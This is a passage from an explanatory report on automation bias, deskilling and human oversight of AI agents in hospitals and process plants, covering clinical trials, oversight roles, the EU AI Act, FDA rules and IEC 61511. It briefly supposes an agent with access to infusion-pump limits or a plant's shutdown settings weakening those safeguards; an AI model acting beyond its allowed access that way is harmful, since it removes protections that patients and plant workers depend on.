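Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after too many false or unhelpful ones, is another cause. Sánchez describes how hundreds of US hospitals deployed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

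Those figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them, along with about 160 patients who did not have it, so staff faced roughly seven false alerts for each real one. Of the 818 or so patients it did not flag, 44 had sepsis. That is 5.4%, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so the absence of an alert gave nurses almost no reason to feel reassured.

Reducing false alerts is not enough by itself, since Penda's officers often didn't act fully on red alerts that experts judged sound.

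### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians who have learned about its dangers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources.

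Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

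These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they include three cases where both groups received the same advice. If the groups scored equally on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where reasoning scores must have been about 28 points lower.

Being misled may not explain all of that loss. The comparison group had correct advice, so even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would have had less help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used different cases, AI raised physicians' average scores by 7 to 10 points. If correct advice helped about as much here, most of the 28 points would still be due to automation bias, but a third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

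The trial also can't show whether the training helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had completed it, so untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training does not eliminate the problem.

### Novices and experts

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

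A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false alarms from AI affect the reading of brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The table shows the mammogram results, as Sánchez reports them, beside the results for the brain scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

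| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | Brain scans rated clear with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

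Experience helped readers in both experiments, but it fully protected them only in the brain-scan experiment. That difference could be due to chance, since each brain-scan figure rests on just 30 readings. It could also be because the AI marked a specific spot on each brain scan, which an expert can inspect, while the mammogram suggestions gave only a conclusion.

The brain scan experiment also shows why researchers need a reading without AI. Readers working without AI still failed to rate more than a third of these scans as clear. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts automation bias whenever the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so it includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

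Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. Replacing the agent with a senior colleague would therefore not remove the bias toward accepting advice, although a colleague's mistakes would reach fewer patients.

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than in normal use, 30% of the time for the mammograms and 50% for the physicians' written cases. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so clinicians might catch an even smaller share when errors are rare. But the participants knew their mistakes would not harm patients and may have checked less carefully than they would at work. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead qualified people, but not how often it does so in practice.

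### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Taib and colleagues (2026) studied errors of omission by tracking the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, the median share of cancers missed by the AI that the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

This is a severe loss, but it is compatible with AI improving screening overall. Suppose the AI marks a share *s* of all cancers and raises readers' sensitivity on those by *g* percentage points, while lowering it by 32 points on the cancers it misses. Readers then find more cancers in total if

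*sg* > 32(1 − *s*)

If the AI marks 90% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points in detecting those offsets a 32-point loss on the rest. If it marks only 70%, the gain has to be nearly 14 points. A good detection rate in a trial such as MASAI therefore doesn't show that readers are still looking for what the AI misses. The 32-point figure is a rough guide at best, because the study by Taib and colleagues was small and used a deliberately difficult set of cases.

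### Evidence from a working clinic

Automation bias may be weaker when doctors see real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialist consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and call the result compelling evidence against physicians directly adopting the chatbot's content.

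The result is encouraging but shows little about how physicians handle the chatbot's mistakes. If the physicians usually reached the same conclusions as the chatbot, their notes would look alike whether they had checked its work or just accepted it. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to examine the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

### Colonoscopy after AI

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists with a higher adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, prevent more cancers.

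At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

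The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The drop seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. However, advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare to rule out a meaningful change.

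### Other explanations for the drop

After introducing AI, the centres assigned its use by date, but the main comparison was between two periods that were not randomised. The study also had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have contributed to the result.

Changes in the patients' age and sex are unlikely to explain the drop. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised it. After adjustment for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced.

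A heavier workload is a more serious possibility. The analysis covers 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, of which 648 were done without AI and 734 with it. The same 19 endoscopists therefore did about 74% more colonoscopies in a period of similar length, and may have hurried.

Even if AI caused the drop, it may reflect a habit of waiting for the software to mark something rather than "deskilling". It would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost a skill in three months while still practising it on nearly half of their patients. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image with AI assistance.

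van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, endoscopists may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent, degraded or wrong. That is a fair point, but the study measured no improvement elsewhere that would show where the effort had gone.

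In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if endoscopists in a colonoscopy trial use AI on some days and become less attentive on the others, the comparison group's results will get worse and AI will look better than it is. A meta-analysis cited in their study found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points in 20 randomised trials. A six-point drop in those trials' comparison groups would account for most of that benefit, although nobody has shown that such a drop occurred.

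### A trial that removed the AI again

A later study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

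| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The 31% reduction in Poland lies outside that range, although the studies measured different things.

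Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The phases also ran in a fixed order over many months, so skills gained through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI. A better trial would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform without AI.

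### Manual skills in the plant

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of plant operators' manual skills before and after they worked with an AI agent. The experiment in the simulated formaldehyde plant tested situation awareness over a few minutes and did not track skill over months. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had diminished airline pilots' manual flying skills, but flying by instruments is a different task from running a chemical process.

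There is good reason to expect a loss of skill. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. If the column ran continuously, four years of AI control would have replaced about 140,000 rounds of adjustments, far more practice than the Polish endoscopists missed. ENEOS Materials could measure any loss by timing how long these operators take to stabilise a simulated column by hand, then comparing their times with those of operators who still control a similar column themselves.

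### Judging before seeing the advice

Sánchez recommends that clinicians list their own diagnoses before consulting an AI, but notes that nobody has evaluated how such habits affect diagnostic performance. The closest evidence is the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI's second opinion improved physicians' answers more often than it worsened them. The researchers did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show how well answering first protects physicians against wrong advice.

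Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice takes time, which an operator facing a pressure dip may not have. It can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In the same trial, seeing the advice first led to better final diagnoses and next steps.

### Displayed uncertainty

The best direct test of a countermeasure is a second trial by the group that gave wrong advice to physicians in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

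One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This useful gain may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. When a model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other models may well make the same one and produce a green light. The trial also tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing.

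Running three extra models for each case costs money and can delay the advice. A green light may also encourage clinicians to stop checking, which would be risky if the light were no more reliable than Penda's green tick.

### Explanations

Experiments described earlier found that explanations did little to help people resist wrong advice, but a study of radiologists is more encouraging. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, one group saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw a step-by-step rationale. The researchers left in the model's real mistakes. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were the most accurate overall.

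Higher overall accuracy could come from accepting more good advice as well as from rejecting bad advice. But a step-by-step rationale at least contains claims a radiologist can check against the image. If the model bases its diagnosis on fluid around the lung and she sees none, she has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

Other kinds of explanation are harder to check. Sánchez warns that different methods of explaining a prediction after it is made can contradict each other. Explanations also take time to read, and a long one for every routine draft could use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

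### Planted errors and lighter workloads

A hospital could mix deliberately faulty drafts with real ones and tell each reviewer straight away when she misses one. This would measure how many errors she catches and might keep her alert. Planting errors works as a measure, since the experiments on wrong advice rely on it, but there seems to be no trial showing that it makes clinicians or operators more vigilant in daily work.

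Frequent errors alone are evidently not enough to make clinicians catch them, because the physicians in Pakistan were misled even though half of the cases contained an error. But they had no feedback during the test, and a hospital that planted errors would provide it.

The main drawback of planting errors in drafts is the time it takes to measure a doctor's catch rate. If 1% of her 50 daily drafts contain planted errors, she sees one every two days and needs about 200 working days to review the 100 required for a reasonable estimate. Ten doctors together would need only 20 days, but the result would describe the group and could hide one very poor reviewer. The software must also stop a planted draft from reaching a patient if someone approves it.

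Limiting how many drafts or alerts each person handles is sensible, but none of these trials tested it. More time would probably help reviewers who are rushing, but it may not help those who trust the agent too much, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case on average. Longer reviews also leave less time for other work. If ten doctors each review 50 drafts a day, one more minute per draft takes more than eight hours of their combined time.

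Raising the threshold for alerts is cheaper, but staff who rely on the warnings will then make more errors of omission.

### Practice without the agent

van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never develop the skill. None of them tested these proposals.

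After the software arrived, endoscopists in the Polish study still did 47% of the analysed colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the drop, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, as might practice with feedback on what the endoscopist missed.

Practising without AI on real patients also puts those patients at a disadvantage. If the software really raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would leave an adenoma undetected in about eight more of every 1,000 patients. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid this.

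To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit at one centre would have to compare about 820 colonoscopies done without AI before the centre introduced it with 820 done without AI afterwards. The Polish endoscopists averaged only 42 each in the first period, so an audit of that length could detect a decline across several centres but not in an individual endoscopist.

Plant operators could take manual control for a short time in each shift, as Bainbridge suggested. Based on Yokogawa's figure of 40% less steam under AI control, one hour of manual control in a 12-hour shift would increase the steam used to control the column's liquid level by about 6%. That is affordable, but operators would only get practice while the process is stable.

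Simulator drills can expose operators to the faults they would face when taking over from an AI agent, without risk to the plant. They require an accurate simulator, trainers and time away from the console. No one has tested whether they preserve the skills of operators who work with AI agents. A company with several crews could do so by giving half of them a monthly drill for a year, then comparing how both groups respond to an agent that acts on a false sensor reading.

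## Who oversees the agent and who answers for harm

A doctor who supervises an agent can reject a bad recommendation, but she usually can't change its limits, see whether it is making the same mistake with other doctors' patients, or switch it off for the whole hospital. Other people have to do those jobs. If nobody does them and a patient is harmed, she may still be blamed because she signed the order.

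### The jobs behind the agent

Someone has to set the agent's limits, and a mistake in setting them affects every case that follows. In a clinic where an agent raises doses by itself, a senior cardiologist and a pharmacist might bar it from doing so when a patient's potassium is above a chosen level. On the coker, process engineers would choose which valves the agent could move.

Someone also has to take the cases that the agent passes on. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to choose those cases, called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a stated probability, say 95%. It acts if the set holds only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. An agent that adjusts a heart drug could act when the set contains only "raise the dose", and call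 a cardiologist when it also contains "hold". The 95% is an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so some of the single answers will still be wrong, and the agent will act on them without calling anyone.

A third job is monitoring the agent's performance after launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change when the patients, the equipment or the way staff code data changes, even if nobody modifies the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can also stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or with one generation of equipment. The person monitoring it therefore needs local accuracy figures as well as the vendor's average.

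The person overseeing an agent needs to know which figures should prompt her to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this as an open research question. Suppose doctors see 200 of an agent's drafts a month and normally reject 5% of them, or about ten. If she investigates whenever they reject 17 or more, she will do so in about one month in 40 even when the true rejection rate hasn't changed. If the true rate doubles, she has about a four in five chance of noticing within the first month. She should also investigate unusually low counts, because the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts.

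Someone must be able to withdraw the agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals approve and document each software update and keep the ability to suspend the system or return to an earlier version. Withdrawal is only safe if staff can do the work without the agent. A hospital that has cut its pharmacy staff because an agent renews prescriptions may be unable to switch the agent off when it should.

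### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and nor does an objection that everyone ignores.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her intervention would do.
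- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose task is so dull that her mind wanders, may lack this.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The conditions are a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result. Sterz and colleagues accept that they are vague, because how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. They still help to identify the weak point in a job. The table applies them to the four roles, and its entries are judgements about a typical hospital or plant.

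| Role | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets limits | Strong before launch, little during a case | Has to foresee failures | Usually adequate | May put output before safety |
| Handles escalations | Depends on the time left | May know little about the case | Weak when tired or overloaded | Usually adequate |
| Monitors performance | May only be able to report | Good on patterns, poor on single cases | Weak if the work is monotonous | May answer to whoever bought the agent |
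| Can withdraw the agent | Strong | Depends on the monitor's reports | Usually adequate | May have championed the purchase |

No single role reliably meets all four criteria. The person who monitors the agent may know that something is wrong but lack the power to stop it, and whoever has that power may not know about the problem. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for an individual, although they say that people can share responsibility. When people in an organisation do share it, effective oversight depends heavily on how quickly they pass information to each other. If a faulty rule affects two patients a day and the monitor reports once a month, about 60 patients could be affected before anyone with the power to withdraw the agent hears of it. It would be safer to let the monitor suspend the agent at once and leave the decision to restart it to someone more senior.

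Formal power to stop an agent isn't always enough. For example, operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. A plant should tell operators in writing that they may stop the agent without permission, and managers should not complain if a stop proves unnecessary.

A supervisor's self-control and intentions depend partly on how the job is designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving the supervisor autonomy. It concedes that designers can't prevent someone with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. That seems right, though a hospital can also avoid some conflicts by not asking the manager who chose the product to judge whether it is failing.

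### Did 12 deployments really have no oversight?

Yesil's blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after deployment. Yesil also says that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

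The review's finding, as Yesil presents it, supports only the claim that the studies didn't report oversight, not that there was none. Researchers who write about building or testing a model have little reason to describe a committee that meets a year later. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers can't easily check whether the reviewers contacted the hospitals or relied only on the published papers.

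Twelve studies would also be a small sample even if none had oversight. By the same reasoning as for the clean cases in Utah's pilot, a random sample of 12 could include no deployments with formal oversight even if up to about 22% of similar deployments had it. Penda Health is a counterexample, since it tracked how officers responded to red alerts after launch.

The lack of reporting is still a problem because hospitals can't copy good practice from papers that leave it out. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) set out to map the evidence on how clinical AI performs and who oversees it after development ends. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* concludes that researchers have argued enough that monitoring is desirable and should now show how to do it.

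### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these good practices into legal duties, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the second is for AI in products that already need safety certification under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

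Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
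- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues compare this list with their own conditions. The ability to override or stop the system gives a person causal power, and understanding the system and its output gives them epistemic access. The list has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give people a reason to comply. It also doesn't mention the system's inputs, such as the readings someone types in at the heart failure clinic.

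The trial in Pakistan with physicians trained in AI suggests that knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Sterz and colleagues also question why the list singles out this bias when exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases can do as much damage.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospitals that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a technology company's blog post, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

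"Authority" is probably the most useful word in Article 26, because it could prevent a hospital from assigning oversight to someone who can only watch. Courts will decide how much authority is enough. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the details, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. But as Sterz and colleagues point out, a court can still find the oversight ineffective.

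Many plant agents will fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not those in refineries or chemical works in general. Article 14 would apply to an agent that helps run a refinery coker only if the agent qualified as high-risk in another way, for example as a safety component of certified equipment.

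### US rules for clinical software

In the United States, the first legal question is whether a clinical agent is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four tests:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or general medical information, such as guidelines.
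- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Those tests are law. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes when the agency intends to act. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the tests. Under its 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify.

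An assistant that retrieves guideline passages and recommends a dose to a cardiologist could plausibly pass all four tests. The software in the MASAI trial would fail because it reads images. An agent that issues a prescription by itself would be hard to fit within the exemption because it does more than recommend. On the A0 to A4 scale, the exemption best fits advisory software.

The exemption depends heavily on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning, and the experiments on wrong advice show how often they miss mistakes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), University of Michigan law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely, and he wants policymakers to reduce that role.

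Even when the FDA has authorised an AI-enabled device, a hospital that wants to know whether it suits its own patients will often have to test it. The agency has authorised more than 1,450 such devices, but its system was not built for products whose performance changes after they reach the market, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The article cites a 2025 analysis in which most of the public summaries that companies file for the most common type of clearance lacked details of study design, sample size or patients' demographics.

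A hospital may be the only overseer of software that falls outside the device rules. One example is the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases. Cognizant reports that hospitals deployed it as decision support without FDA clearance, so only their own governance applied.

### Guidance and standards for plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems, such as distributed control systems, that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it suits the task, and decide who is responsible for it. They also recommend human oversight and a safe way for the plant to keep running or shut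 down if the AI fails. They warn against using large language models to make safety decisions. The guidance is not legally binding.

The international standard IEC 61511 requires a plant to keep its safety system separate enough from its ordinary control system that a fault there can't compromise safety. The standard doesn't cover AI agents specifically, but an agent that adjusts setpoints belongs on the control side, so engineers should not let it change a shutdown limit or bypass a safety sensor.

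The standard also limits the credit engineers can give an ordinary control system when they calculate how well a plant is protected. They can claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of 10 at most. Suppose a dangerous overpressure would happen once a year without protection, and the plant's target is once in 10,000 years. The control system, including the agent, can account for a factor of 10, so other protection has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000, however good the agent's record is. This rule is sensible for agents because a few years without an incident provide very little evidence about events that rare.

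IEC 61511 is a voluntary standard, but it can gain legal force indirectly. US process safety regulations require employers to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. A company that departs from it would have to show that its own approach is sound.

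| Rule | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Binding law; same dates |
| 21st Century Cures Act exemption | Makers of US decision support software | Binding law; in force |
| FDA decision support guidance | Makers of US decision support software | Guidance, revised January 2026 |
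| CISA and partners' AI principles | Operators of plants and infrastructure | Guidance, published December 2025 |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Voluntary standard; regulators may treat it as good practice |

The clinical rules focus far more on the person who reviews the agent, while plants also have a tradition of safeguards that work when that person fails. Hospitals have partial equivalents, such as a pharmacist's check or an infusion pump that blocks an extreme dose. An agent with access to both the prescription and the pump's limits would weaken these safeguards, just as an agent that could change a plant's shutdown settings would.

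### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest person, even if she had little control over it, while the technology and the organisations behind it escape blame. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a valve had stuck open and the light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close.

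An approval gate could easily become a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failures. A doctor who signs 50 drafts a day, with a minute for each and without seeing the underlying records, has formally approved everything the agent does. If one of those drafts harms a patient, the vendor can say that a doctor was in the loop, and the hospital can say that she should have read it more carefully.

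Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to show what is wrong with that. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are three of the same conditions that make oversight effective. A hospital that denies a doctor the time or information to catch errors therefore makes her oversight ineffective and also loses its grounds for blaming her. (Legal responsibility can differ, as Sterz and colleagues caution.)

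In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had a meaningful choice. They may have been right about their position, but the finding is also a bad sign for safety, because people who think they can't affect the outcome have less reason to pay attention.

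### The case for a named person

Patients can fairly reply to Elish that somebody has to answer for what happens to them. In focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, they wanted medical decisions to remain with an identifiable physician. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. If everyone shares responsibility for an agent, each person can assume that another is watching it, and an injured patient may not know whom to ask for an explanation.

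Naming a responsible person can also protect workers. If a plant names the engineer who approved an agent's limits, an operator knows whom to call when the limits look wrong, and investigators can question someone besides the operator.

The physicians in the prostate cancer study agreed that they are ultimately responsible but objected that they don't control how AI systems work. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought that unlikely. Patients need to know who is responsible, but that doesn't have to be whoever clicked "approve" if someone else had more power over the outcome. A doctor should answer for a single bad decision that they had the time and information to catch. If an agent makes the same mistake with many patients, responsibility should fall on the person who could have changed its limits or withdrawn it.

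Accountability rules can also discourage clinicians from correcting the agent. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends that clinicians log each override with a brief reason. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to justify an override may let a wrong output stand because they can't explain their doubts well enough. A clinician who follows the agent doesn't have to give a reason. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals, and by accepting "it didn't look right" as a reason for an override.

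### Who is legally liable

People often mix up several questions when they dispute who is responsible. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability, the treating clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor the system, and the vendor's duty to keep it accurate and be open about how it works. It finds that all four are poorly defined. In one study it reviewed, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

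Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum" but stresses that some law still applies. Courts can use existing rules on negligence and defective products, even if those rules weren't written with agents in mind. Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities throughout a system's life, from purchase to incident investigation, and giving patients a way to learn what happened and seek redress.

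Existing rules tend to hold healthcare providers responsible when AI contributes to harm. In *When Machines Malpractice*, the lawyer Usback (2025) expects providers in Australia to remain the main accountable parties, because courts are unlikely to accept reliance on AI as a defence. When an AI acts independently, liability would have to rest with the hospital that deployed it or the clinicians who supervised it. A hospital is also generally liable for its employees' negligence, so an injured patient can often claim against it even when a doctor made the mistake. The doctor then avoids some of the cost but may still face damage to her reputation or a complaint to her licensing board.

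The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It should help patients injured by a faulty agent, but it doesn't settle who is liable when the agent worked as intended and the hospital gave staff too little time to check it.

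Few countries have rules specific to AI. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region, published in November 2025, in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had standards that made clear who is liable when an AI system makes an error.

### What professionals expect

Many doctors already assume they will take the blame when something goes wrong and AI was involved. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, a small survey, 38% of respondents held the clinician alone responsible, the most common single answer. Another 48% thought the clinician shared responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. Only 14% left the clinician out, and nobody held the developer alone responsible.

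*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports German interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviews were about agents that could carry out several steps of clinical or administrative work by themselves. Both groups expected to remain responsible. Nurses talked more than physicians about having to notice a problem and deal with it at the bedside, and one said that "the patient isn't going to talk to the AI about it". Physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes.

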